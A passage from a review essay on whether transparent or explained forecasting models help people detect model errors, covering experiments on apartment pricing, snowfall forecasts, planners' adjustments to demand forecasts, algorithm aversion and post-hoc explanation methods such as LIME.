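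The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's. The third experiment is consistent with this advice but doesn't establish it, because the early estimate wasn't the only change from the earlier experiments. Participants also no longer guessed the model's output, and they practised on three apartments instead of ten.

### Overload, anchoring and a formula that seems to check out

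Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. The first is information overload, in which extra numbers on the screen draw attention away from the apartment. A participant busy with multipliers may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The second is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number already in mind.

Anchoring could have worked through participants' own guesses of the model's price, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments while they gave their final estimate. Someone who knew the short formula would guess about $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment and start from there. Participants with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, as a person would, so they guessed lower and started from a more sensible number. In the third experiment, the number on the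 screen was each participant's own early estimate, which the model could not have influenced.

The fourth experiment suggests that anchoring on the guess is not the whole explanation. Nobody in that experiment made a guess, yet among people who saw no warning, those with a clear model still corrected it less. The warning's benefit is consistent with overload, since a message that redirects attention should help people whose attention has wandered.

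If overload from extra numbers were the only problem, the clear eight-feature model should have done the most harm, because it put the most numbers on the screen. But in both of the first two experiments, the clear two-feature group's average stayed closest to the model's inflated price. Overload and anchoring may both have played a part.

A short formula may also be persuasive. A participant who multiplies out the numbers and gets $1.5 million may feel they have checked the price, when they have checked only the arithmetic. A small trial run before the third experiment gives this some support. Participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Those with the clear two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it, probably because they had learned the formula and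 were applying it themselves. This would normally help, since the model usually outperformed them, but it would also lead them to value every bathroom at $350,000, regardless of the apartment.

The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so their data cannot distinguish among these explanations. None of the three explains why clear models gave no advantage even when the warning had directed everyone's attention to the layout. This is likely because every participant could see the clue in the apartment's description. The formula would have helped someone explain the mistake, but people can correct a price without explaining what went wrong.

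### When only the extra information gives the fault away

Short's snowfall experiments are closer to the case of the missing promotion uplift, because in one of them participants could discover the fault only from the extra information. Each student saw ten forecasts with raw data and ten without, and decided each time whether to close the school. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for the others.

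The raw data were four signs: icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm's direction. Each additional sign that pointed to heavy snow raised the implied snowfall, from 2–4 inches for one sign to 8–10 inches for all four. Short did not tell the students this rule.

In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, so it could not expose an error. The 202 students in the analysis made fewer correct decisions when they had the raw data. Still, 78% preferred the forecasts with raw data, and more than half thought those forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable.

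In the second experiment, with 161 students, the algorithm miscalculated, and the raw data matched the snow that later fell. When students could see the raw data, they followed the forecasts less often but did not make significantly more correct decisions. About 84% preferred having the raw data. Students also rated their trust in the forecasts higher when they had the raw data, even though they followed the forecasts less, so higher trust ratings are poor evidence of what people will do.

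The icons may have made the students somewhat better at picking out wrong forecasts, even though their accuracy did not change. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts are wrong, and a student rejects ten at random. On average, three of those will be wrong and seven right, so the student's accuracy falls from 70% to 66%. To stay at 70%, the student has to reject five wrong forecasts and five right ones, which is better than chance, but the right forecasts rejected cancel the gain from the wrong ones. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show whether this happened.

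The forecasts with raw data and those without were different sets of ten, which also weakens the comparison. In the 90% condition, the only wrong forecast without raw data was for exactly 6 inches, the threshold for closing the school, where students were most inclined to doubt the system. The only wrong forecast with raw data was for 4 inches. A student who distrusted borderline forecasts could have caught the first error by luck but not the second. This may have made the raw data look less useful than they were and may explain part of the drop in accuracy in the first experiment.

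### How well must someone read the extra information?

Simple arithmetic explains part of the students' difficulty. Suppose the raw data are always right, as in Short's second experiment, but a person sometimes misreads them. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who overrides the forecast whenever the raw data seem to disagree with it is in effect ignoring the forecast, so they will be right exactly as often as they read the raw data correctly.

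| What the person does | Correct decisions if 70% of forecasts are right | Correct decisions if 90% of forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every forecast | 70% | 90% |
| Follows own reading, misreading 1 case in 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Follows own reading, misreading 1 case in 20 | 95% | 95% |

Someone who misreads one case in four gains 5 percentage points of accuracy by overriding the weaker system and loses 15 by overriding the better one. The same display can therefore help with one system and do harm with another, even if users read it equally well. This calculation slightly underestimates users, who could override only when the conflict is glaring and otherwise defer to the forecast. Still, as a system gets better, its users have to read the evidence more accurately for overriding to help.

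This fits Short's conclusion that raw data are most useful when a system is less reliable. Short also describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024), in which people used automated advice to plan missions for uncrewed vehicles. More transparency raised their accuracy when the advice was right 65% of the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time.

Training might help more than a richer display. Several of Short's students said the icons confused them, and a professional who reads pressure charts every day would surely misread fewer of the icons.

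### Choosing a model and predicting it

Two recent studies test abilities that are easy to mistake for catching errors. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could get help from a model with an average error of about 80 bicycles, and they could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

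Their model was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. In an invented example, it might start from a baseline of 190 bicycles, add 250 for the evening rush hour, subtract 90 for rain, and add 40 for a warm day, for a prediction of 390. Half of the participants saw the predictions with graphs of these effects, and the other half saw the predictions without the graphs. The researchers also varied whether participants could change the model's predictions.

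Bohlen and colleagues found that people who saw the graphs were slightly more willing to use the model and slightly more accurate, but neither difference was significant. Letting people change the predictions clearly affected whether they used the model. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the graphs. Only 180 participants had to choose between using the model and doing without it, 97 with the graphs and 83 without. If around half of them chose the model, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

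The bicycle study also provides little evidence about detection. The researchers planted no fault in the model, so it made only ordinary forecasting errors. The participants who had to choose did so once, before making any predictions, so their choice could not depend on whether a particular forecast looked wrong. Of the 280 participants, 68 predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. Some may have noticed real weaknesses, but each person made only 20 predictions, and someone who makes tiny random changes to 20 of the model's forecasts will beat it nearly half the time by luck.

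The other study, *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,250 people on whether they could predict how 25 algorithms rank posts in a social media feed. Participants saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, but were told nothing about how the algorithm worked. They then said which of two new posts it would rank higher, so random guesses would be right half the time.

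The researchers argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

- Its concept is available, meaning that people know it and it comes readily to mind.
- Its concept is compact, meaning that people can hold it as a single idea and not a mixture of several.
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the concept as the person would.

Participants predicted best when an algorithm met all three conditions, and did little better than chance when it failed even one. The algorithm's internal complexity mattered much less, so people can sometimes predict how an opaque system will behave. Participants could predict a large language model that ranked posts by a familiar idea, but some algorithms that only counted words confused them.

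Being able to predict a model's output may be of limited use for catching its errors. By the condition of alignment, people predict an algorithm well when it does what they would do, and an error is usually a case where it does something else. The black-box participants in the apartment study expected the model to discount the extra bathrooms, and it didn't, so they predicted its output incorrectly. But their surprise may have been useful, because a surprising price gives people a reason to check it. Someone who knew the formula would have predicted $1.5 million and not been surprised to see it. Popowski and colleagues note that earlier research treats predicting an AI system and detecting its errors as distinct tasks.

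### Why a meta-analysis found fewer errors

The experiments described so far give little support to transparency, but a larger body of research suggests that it helps. Short reports figures from a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which pooled the results of many studies and found that transparency reduced people's error rate, with an effect size of −0.99. If this figure is in standard deviations, as is usual, the effect is large, about five times the size of the one in the first apartment experiment and in the opposite direction. Short also cites a 2022 review by Van de Merwe and colleagues, in which several studies found that more transparency did not improve accuracy, but none found that it significantly reduced it.

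Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Sargent and colleagues separated routine work from "failure recovery", when the automation fails. Transparency reduced errors in both, but the effect was −1.02 in routine work and only −0.44 after a failure. Most of the overall benefit therefore comes from situations when the system was working properly. People who understand what the automation is doing may work faster and make fewer mistakes themselves without becoming much better at catching the automation's mistakes.

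An effect of −0.44 would still be useful. But transparency also increased people's dependence on the automation during failures, with an effect of 0.92. It is odd that people would rely more on a failing system and yet make fewer errors. The two averages may come from different sets of studies, or "dependence" may have included sensible use of the parts that still worked. Without the separate results, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from people rejecting bad output.

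The meaning of "transparency" differs too. In the apartment experiments, participants saw a formula. In the research that Sargent and colleagues pooled, transparency could also mean showing raw data or the system's confidence in its prediction. A low confidence rating on a doubtful forecast shows the user which case to check, whereas a formula is the same for every forecast. A line reading "promotion found: none" beside next week's forecast would probably help the ice cream planner more than the full equation. The value of pointing users to specific problems would explain why the warning helped in the fourth apartment experiment, as well as much of the benefit in the meta-analysis, although none of these studies compared such a line directly with a formula.

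Short describes a model by Wickens and colleagues (2015) in which a person overriding automation has to notice the error, interpret it, and then act. Different displays may help at different steps. The bathroom warning helped people notice a strange apartment. The snowfall icons made students more willing to act, but many could not interpret them. A formula mainly helps users interpret an error, and it does not help a user who has not noticed a problem.

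### Who is looking, and for what?

The people in these experiments were mostly beginners with little at stake. The apartment participants were members of the public who received a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of their accuracy. Short's participants were students, around 20 years old on average, who took part for course credit. Neither group had weeks of experience with the system. Professional forecasters know their field far better, but their changes to forecasts do not always improve accuracy.

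Money alone probably doesn't explain the results, since seeing the model didn't help significantly in the bicycle study even when participants were offered a bonus. Knowledge and purpose may matter more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that they used the visible formula themselves when they designed the odd apartments. They could easily see that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they made up apartments that would expose the flaw. Participants who saw the same formula failed to correct the mistake.

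The makers were looking for a weakness in the model as a whole and had time to try strange combinations of features, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another with a formula that had worked well for nearly all of them. None of these experiments asked people to inspect a model for flaws before relying on it, so they don't show whether ordinary users could find the bathroom problem if asked to.

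## When do people's adjustments repair a forecast, and when do they spoil it?

In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the short formula barely changed its worst price estimate. Planners in companies tend to adjust too much instead. They change the computer's forecasts all the time, and many of their changes make the forecasts worse. Other changes account for events that the computer could not include.

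### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a retailer and from three manufacturers of drugs, food and cleaning products. In each company, software used a simple statistical method to forecast each product's sales from its past sales alone, so somebody had to allow for coming promotions by hand. Planners changed some of the forecasts, often in meetings with colleagues from sales, marketing and production.

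At the three manufacturers, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the manufacturers' errors as a percentage of actual sales.

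| Planners' change | Forecasts | Median error, before → after | Mean error, before → after | Changed in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4,013 | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 34% |
| Lowered | 3,392 | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 28% |

When planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error grew by more than a third, so some of the increases must have produced very large errors.

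The planners were fairly good at noticing which forecasts were off. The forecasts they raised had typically been about 10% too low, and the ones they lowered had been 14% too high. After the changes, the lowered forecasts were about right, but the planners had overcorrected the raised ones, which were now 9% too high.

An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast as long as it is less than twice the correction needed, so some overshooting does no harm. If the model forecasts 400 tubs of ice cream and the store will sell 600, any figure between 400 and 800 is more accurate than the model's forecast. A planner who enters 850 is right that the forecast is too low but still makes it worse. Of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, about a third stopped short of actual sales, a third overshot, and a third went in the wrong direction, which always makes a forecast worse.

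Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute harmful upward adjustments mainly to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They looked for evidence that planners had merely expected a promotion's effect too early, but found none. They think large adjustments do well because making one takes nerve, so planners save them for when they have solid information. Many small adjustments seemed to serve only to show that somebody had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people tire.

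Fildes and Goodwin calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised the average improvement from 3.6 percentage points to over 20. This looks too high, because 20 points is the improvement among only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they adjusted, including the raised ones that a ban would have left unchanged, the improvement would be about 9 points, still more than double what the planners achieved.

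When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, its average error rose from 32% to 65%, but they were often choosing a stock level that demand would rarely exceed rather than predicting sales. If the system forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 to be safe. They still called the result a forecast, so another manager could easily have mistaken it for expected sales.

These records come from ordinary work, not an experiment, and planners chose which forecasts to change and by how much. Their large adjustments therefore probably did well because they had better information in those cases. Telling planners to make bigger changes would not give them that information.

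### Later evidence from companies

The pattern has held at least once since, in a 2021 case study by Fildes and Goodwin at a British drug company, which Feddersen (2024) describes in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. Large reductions again improved the forecasts, while increases, especially small ones, lowered accuracy on average.

Newer systems use far more than past sales, which leaves planners less to add. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) studied machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company sold to a large Chinese online retailer. They compared forecasts made by the system alone, with people stepping in at the main stages, and with people taking part at every stage. People helped most when the forecast horizon was long and demand was fairly predictable,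 and least when the horizon was short and demand was uncertain. The researchers matched products on features such as price and turnover, but the products may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

An older study suggests the opposite about uncertainty. Feddersen reports that Sanders and Ritzman (1992) found that experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical forecast when sales were steady and better when sales varied a lot. Both results could be right. Planners can beat a model when sales jump because of events they hear about in advance, such as a big customer's order, but not when sales jump at random.

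### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason for overriding a formula. Suppose a model predicts how likely people are to go to the cinema, and you know that one of them has just broken a leg. You would be right to ignore the model's prediction for that person, however accurate it is on average. Forecasters call such a fact a broken-leg cue. If the model already includes the cue, the correction will count it twice.

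Suppose the supermarket's head office agrees a half-price ice cream promotion by phone on Friday, too late for the promotion calendar. The model has no record of the promotion and forecasts 400 tubs. The planner has heard about the call and knows that promotions raise ice cream sales by 50%, so changes the forecast to 400 × 1.5 = 600. If the store sells 600, the change has removed an error of 200 tubs.

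Now suppose a colleague did add the promotion to the calendar, so the model forecasts 400 × 1.5 = 600. If the planner assumes the promotion is still missing and adds 50%, the order becomes 600 × 1.5 = 900, which is 300 tubs too many. The planner knows the same fact and reasons the same way as before, but the adjustment now creates an error larger than the one it was meant to fix.

The planner could probably guess from recent ice cream sales whether the forecast of 600 already includes the promotion. When a product's sales are erratic, the planner can't tell from the number alone. They need to know what information went into the forecast, but they don't need to know how the model combined it.

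People also adjust forecasts based on information that is too weak to justify a change. Feddersen describes an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011) in which participants kept adjusting forecasts in response to rumours that gave only the direction of the change and were right 62.5% of the time. In another study that Feddersen reviews, knowledge of the particular product made forecasts significantly more accurate, but general knowledge of the industry did not.

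Planners can easily mistake noise for information because they can find an explanation for almost any movement in a sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example from financial news. After American forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, Bloomberg used the capture to explain a rise in US government bond prices, and half an hour later used it to explain a fall.

### One weight for every forecast

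A planner who sometimes has a broken-leg cue should override the model in those cases and follow it in the rest. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's instead, and that their weight of advice stays about the same whatever they know. This is called naïve advice-weighting. In the following invented example, the weight is always 0.5, so the planner moves halfway to the algorithm's figure every week.

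| Week | Algorithm | Planner's own forecast | Average of the two | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner knows of a promotion missing from the calendar | 400 | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| The planner knows nothing extra | 400 | 340 | 370 | 400 |

The planner adjusts the forecast too little in the promotion week, missing by 100 tubs, and too much in the ordinary week, missing by 30. If one week in ten has a promotion that the forecast leaves out, the planner's average error is (1 × 100 + 9 × 30) / 10 = 37 tubs. Accepting every forecast would give an average error of (1 × 200 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 20 tubs, so the planner would do better never to adjust the forecast, despite having valuable knowledge.

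Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Error fell by 25% because people became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. In a third experiment, the researchers discouraged any averaging and told participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of what they alone knew, which cut error by 34%.

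*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* offers a mathematical argument for the same approach. Companies usually ask experts for a complete forecast, but the paper proposes asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that only the expert has. The planner in the table might think that ordinary sales are 340 and that the promotion will add 200, which makes a complete forecast of 540. If the planner is asked only for the adjustment, the 200 is added to the algorithm's 400, and the final forecast is 600. This keeps the planner's mistake about ordinary sales out of the forecast.

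Simply asking people to explain an adjustment may help. In a study by Goodwin (2000) that Feddersen cites, people made fewer harmful adjustments when they had to explicitly request a change or give a reason for it, and they still made the useful ones. A company that logs the reasons can also check later which were sound. Outright restrictions are riskier, since in the 2011 rumour experiment they could lead people to make larger and more harmful changes.

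### After people see a model err

Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated algorithm aversion in five studies. In three of them, participants used details from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw no forecasts, and others saw 15 forecasts alongside the true results. These forecasts came from a statistical model, from the participants themselves, or from both.

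In the first study, participants chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and earned a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies.

The participants had no "broken-leg" information to justify that choice, because they had the same data as the model and knew nothing else about the students. They had seen the model make ordinary forecast errors and treated those as a reason to abandon it.

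The choice was also all or nothing, which is unusual in demand planning. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People in the bicycle-hire study were also more willing to use the model when they could change its predictions. Fildes and Goodwin note that small changes can do relatively little damage, so a company might reasonably accept some pointless ones if planners would otherwise go back to forecasting by hand.

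Errors don't always put people off a system. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning) than when they thought it came from a person. They kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

### Showing the parts of a forecast

If people change forecasts because they can't see where the numbers come from, a more open display might calm them down. Feddersen tested this with forecasts of real Walmart food sales. The model was a sum of separate effects. For Memorial Day 2016, a Monday, it forecast one product as follows:

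72 (general level) − 28.4 (time of year) − 16.5 (Monday) + 43.1 (holiday) ≈ 70

The 230 participants in the analysis worked in management or sales or were students aiming for such jobs. Each reviewed two-week forecasts for three products and could earn up to $3 for improving them. One group saw only the forecasts and past sales, another also saw the separate effects, and the third could edit those effects, for instance by redrawing the weekly pattern.

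| Screen | Forecasts people changed | Total change | Average error relative to the model's | Spread of that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Components shown | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Components editable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

A total change of 1 would be as large as the changes needed to make the forecasts perfect, and a relative error above 1 means people made the forecasts worse. The spread is a standard deviation.

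People who saw the components made fewer and smaller adjustments, and their results varied least. Most of the changes they avoided would have done harm, but the average errors of the three groups did not differ significantly. Those who could edit the components left the most forecasts alone, but they also made four of the five largest changes. The tool makes such changes easy, because dragging the Monday effect down by 20 lowers every Monday in the forecast.

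Participants liked the plainest screen best. Those who could edit the components reported understanding the model least, although they had more explanation than the group that saw only the forecast. Feddersen suggests that the screen's complexity made them realise how much they did not understand.

The experiment gave participants almost no good reason to adjust the forecasts, because they had no information that the model lacked. The best policy was usually to accept the forecast, so a participant who had lost interest would have looked the same as one who sensibly trusted the model. The one clear exception was a product whose forecast was visibly too low, and participants improved that forecast considerably. The plain version was also quicker to finish and so paid better per hour, which may have attracted more experienced participants.

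Feddersen had planned a harder test, in which sales of one product had recently risen by 30% on Mondays and fallen by 20% on Tuesdays, but the model still used the old weekly pattern. People who could see the Monday effect would have had a fair chance to find and fix the fault. Participants in a pilot found the whole task overwhelming, so Feddersen dropped this part, and the study didn't test whether seeing the components helps people detect a faulty one.

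### Staff who did better with the model they couldn't read

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from one of two models that performed about equally well, only one of which they could interpret. When they felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret, and they made better decisions with it.

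To find out why, the researchers interviewed 14 people at the company, including 10 of the employees who made these decisions. They concluded that some had engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", meaning that they looked at an interpretable model, overestimated their understanding of the process, found what seemed to be a flaw, and rejected a sound recommendation.

The interviews suggested another explanation, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. The company had involved respected employees in developing and testing the algorithm, and others who felt unsure may have relied on their judgement. If social proofing accounts for much of the result, employees may accept a black box because of who vouches for it, and an interpretable model with the same backing might do as well.

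Both models were good, so an employee who followed either one more closely would usually do better. The result therefore does not show that opacity helps people detect errors. If the uninterpretable model had contained the missing-conversion error from AXA Rosenberg, employees who accepted its recommendations as readily would have done worse.

### Bread orders and computational overconfidence

A laboratory study, reported in the 2024 conference paper *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people to run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 days, most participants could replace their own order with one recommended by an algorithm.

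In this task, good advice looks wrong nearly every day. Suppose demand is equally likely to be any number of loaves from 450 to 550, as it was for half of the participants, and a loaf too many costs as much as a loaf too few. The best order is then 500 every day, although demand will almost never be exactly 500 and the order will miss by 25 loaves on average. A manager who reacts to each miss by ordering the previous day's demand will miss by about 33 on average.

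The researchers varied what people learned about the algorithm. One group got only a general description, and a second learned the reasoning behind its design. A third saw a decision tree that showed, step by step, how the algorithm arrived at each order. A fourth got both the reasoning and the decision tree.

| What people learned about the algorithm | How often they followed it |
|---|---|
| General description only (black box) | 45% |
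| Why it works as it does | 47% |
| How it calculates each order | 40% |
| Both why and how | 36% |

The drop from 45% to 36% is statistically clear, but the drop to 40% is less certain (p = 0.07). Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the algorithm, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than it did. Altintas and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step account gave people "computational overconfidence", a belief that they could work out a better order themselves.

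After seeing their results, they suggested that this happens especially when demand is steady, although they had expected explanations to matter more when demand was uncertain. DeStefano and colleagues saw the effect when employees felt very uncertain. In the bread data, the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between steady and erratic demand, so the question remains open. People followed the algorithm more when demand was erratic (48% of the time against 38%), yet afterwards they said they trusted it less. Their greater willingness to follow it goes against a finding by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), cited by Altintas and colleagues, that people resist algorithms more in uncertain settings.

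Feddersen cites a 2022 study by Lehmann (not the Lehmann who tested weather models), which found that people may distrust an algorithm, and stop using it, if an explanation shows that it is simpler than they think it should be. But simplicity is poor evidence of inaccuracy. At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, using each week's sales as the forecast for the next was more accurate on average than either the forecasting software or the planners' final figures.

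### Knowing the inputs and redoing the calculation

These experiments showed people different things, which may explain why their results on transparency seem to conflict. Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, and accuracy improved. Altintas and colleagues showed how the algorithm calculated its answer, and people followed good advice less often. Planners who know the inputs can check whether the model already includes what they know, but seeing the calculation can tempt them to redo it themselves, usually with less data.

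Another difference is that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied people who sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. People in the bread shop and in Feddersen's experiment had no such information, so knowing more about the inputs could hardly have helped them improve a forecast. An experiment that gave people private information, and compared the effects of showing them a list of inputs and a full account of the calculation, would separate the two explanations.

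A planner who can see the ice cream formula can make the forecast worse by redoing the calculation. Suppose the screen shows "400 × 1.5 = 600". The planner remembers that the last promotion sold 720 tubs, so he or she changes the uplift to 1.8 and enters 720. But the modeller estimated 1.5 from 20 past promotions, including that one. If uplifts vary at random between promotions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.3/√20, or about 0.07. An estimate based on one promotion has a standard error of 0.3, more than four times as large. Seeing the formula probably still makes the planner feel better informed.

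The planner could still be right to question the uplift. If a rival across the road has begun to match every promotion, the uplift of 1.5 is out of date, but nobody can challenge that number without seeing it. A planner who has noticed the rival's posters has reason to lower it, because the sales records may not yet reflect the change. Remembering one unusually good week does not justify raising it, because the model has already counted that week.

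## Do explanations of a black-box model reveal its errors?

A planner can challenge an uplift of 1.5 because the number is on the screen. A neural network has no such number to display, so developers often use a separate method to explain its output afterwards. These post-hoc explanations have helped people confirm faults they already suspected, but they have helped much less when people did not know what to look for. They also often lead users to follow the model more closely, whether it is right or wrong.

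### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. This is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Each input then contributes

contribution = coefficient × (value − average value)

The short apartment-price formula is linear, with coefficients of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Suppose the average apartment has 1.5 bathrooms and 900 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,165,000. The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms then gets this explanation:

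| | This apartment | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (average apartment) | | | $1,165,000 |
| Bathrooms | 3 | 1.5 | $350,000 × 1.5 = +$525,000 |
| Square feet | 726 | 900 | $1,000 × (−174) = −$174,000 |
| Predicted price | | | $1,516,000 |

The table describes the model accurately, since the extra bathrooms did add $525,000 to the predicted price. But nothing in the table marks that as a mistake, and someone who knows little about apartments could take it as a good reason for a high price. Readers would need an estate agent's knowledge, or at least some thought about one-bedroom homes, to see that no buyer would pay that much for the extra bathrooms. The number of bedrooms would be the best clue, but the table has no row for it because the model ignores bedrooms.

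An attribution would help the ice cream planner more. If one week in five has a promotion, the average uplift is 1.1 and an average forecast is 440 tubs. When the calendar bug hides next week's promotion, the forecast drops to 400 and the explanation includes the row "no promotion: −40". The planner knows that there is a promotion, so the row shows that the model has missed it.

A black box has no coefficients to read off, so the explanation method has to estimate them. Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, describe a popular method called LIME. It creates many slightly altered versions of the case, records what the black box predicts for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

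L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g approximates the black box f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes the complexity of g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Explanations of a black-box model can be wrong about the model itself. For example, a model might forecast 400 tubs at any temperature up to 20°C and 30 more for each degree above that. One way to explain its forecast for a 20°C day is to fit a straight line evenly to temperatures on both sides. That line has a slope of 15, so the explanation would be that each degree adds 15 tubs, when the model actually adds none up to 20°C and 30 per degree above it.

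### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, since one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which ones fall in the other 10%.

An explanation may reproduce every prediction and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a separate model could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race. Its explanation would be "because they are black", even though the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded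 that COMPAS depended on race. An unfaithful explanation can therefore lead users to see errors that don't exist, as well as to miss real ones.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much faithfulness matters to users. They showed 200 people graphs of data over time, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A coloured heatmap was meant to mark the part of the graph behind each decision. Its overlap with the true part was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more graphs.

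People predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did well, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people given a misleading explanation won't necessarily feel confused by it.

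The task was to predict the AI, not to catch its errors. Explanations may also affect users who don't understand them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a paper on written reasons from language models, lists several studies in which explanations increased agreement with a model whether or not it was right.

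A plausible-sounding explanation can be worse for detecting errors than an absurd one. "+$525,000 for bathrooms" gives the user something to question. If a method turned the same fault into a sensible-sounding paragraph about spacious facilities, the user would lose that clue.

### Giving the advice more weight

Burkart and colleagues compared a readable model with a black box, with and without explanations. They asked 80 people recruited online to predict the final grades of five Portuguese school students on a scale from 0 to 20. Participants made a first guess, received a model's prediction, and could then revise their guess. One group got predictions from a linear regression and saw which student characteristics raised or lowered the grade. The other three groups got predictions from a random forest. The first of these saw no explanation, the second saw a local explanation for each student,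 generated by LIME, and the third saw a global explanation consisting of three representative students.

| Model | Explanation | Weight of advice | Average error, first guess → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Readable model | 0.59 | 6.48 → 5.12 |
| Random forest | None | 0.42 | 6.32 → 4.51 |
| Random forest | Local | 0.56 | 6.01 → 3.70 |
| Random forest | Global | 0.55 | 6.12 → 3.93 |

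The study's main conclusion is that people did not make more use of the readable model, a regression, than of the black-box forests. Its figures support this only for the explained forests, which people gave about as much weight as the regression. They gave the unexplained forest significantly less weight than the regression, even though the forest was the better model, with an average error of 2.90 points against the regression's 4.64.

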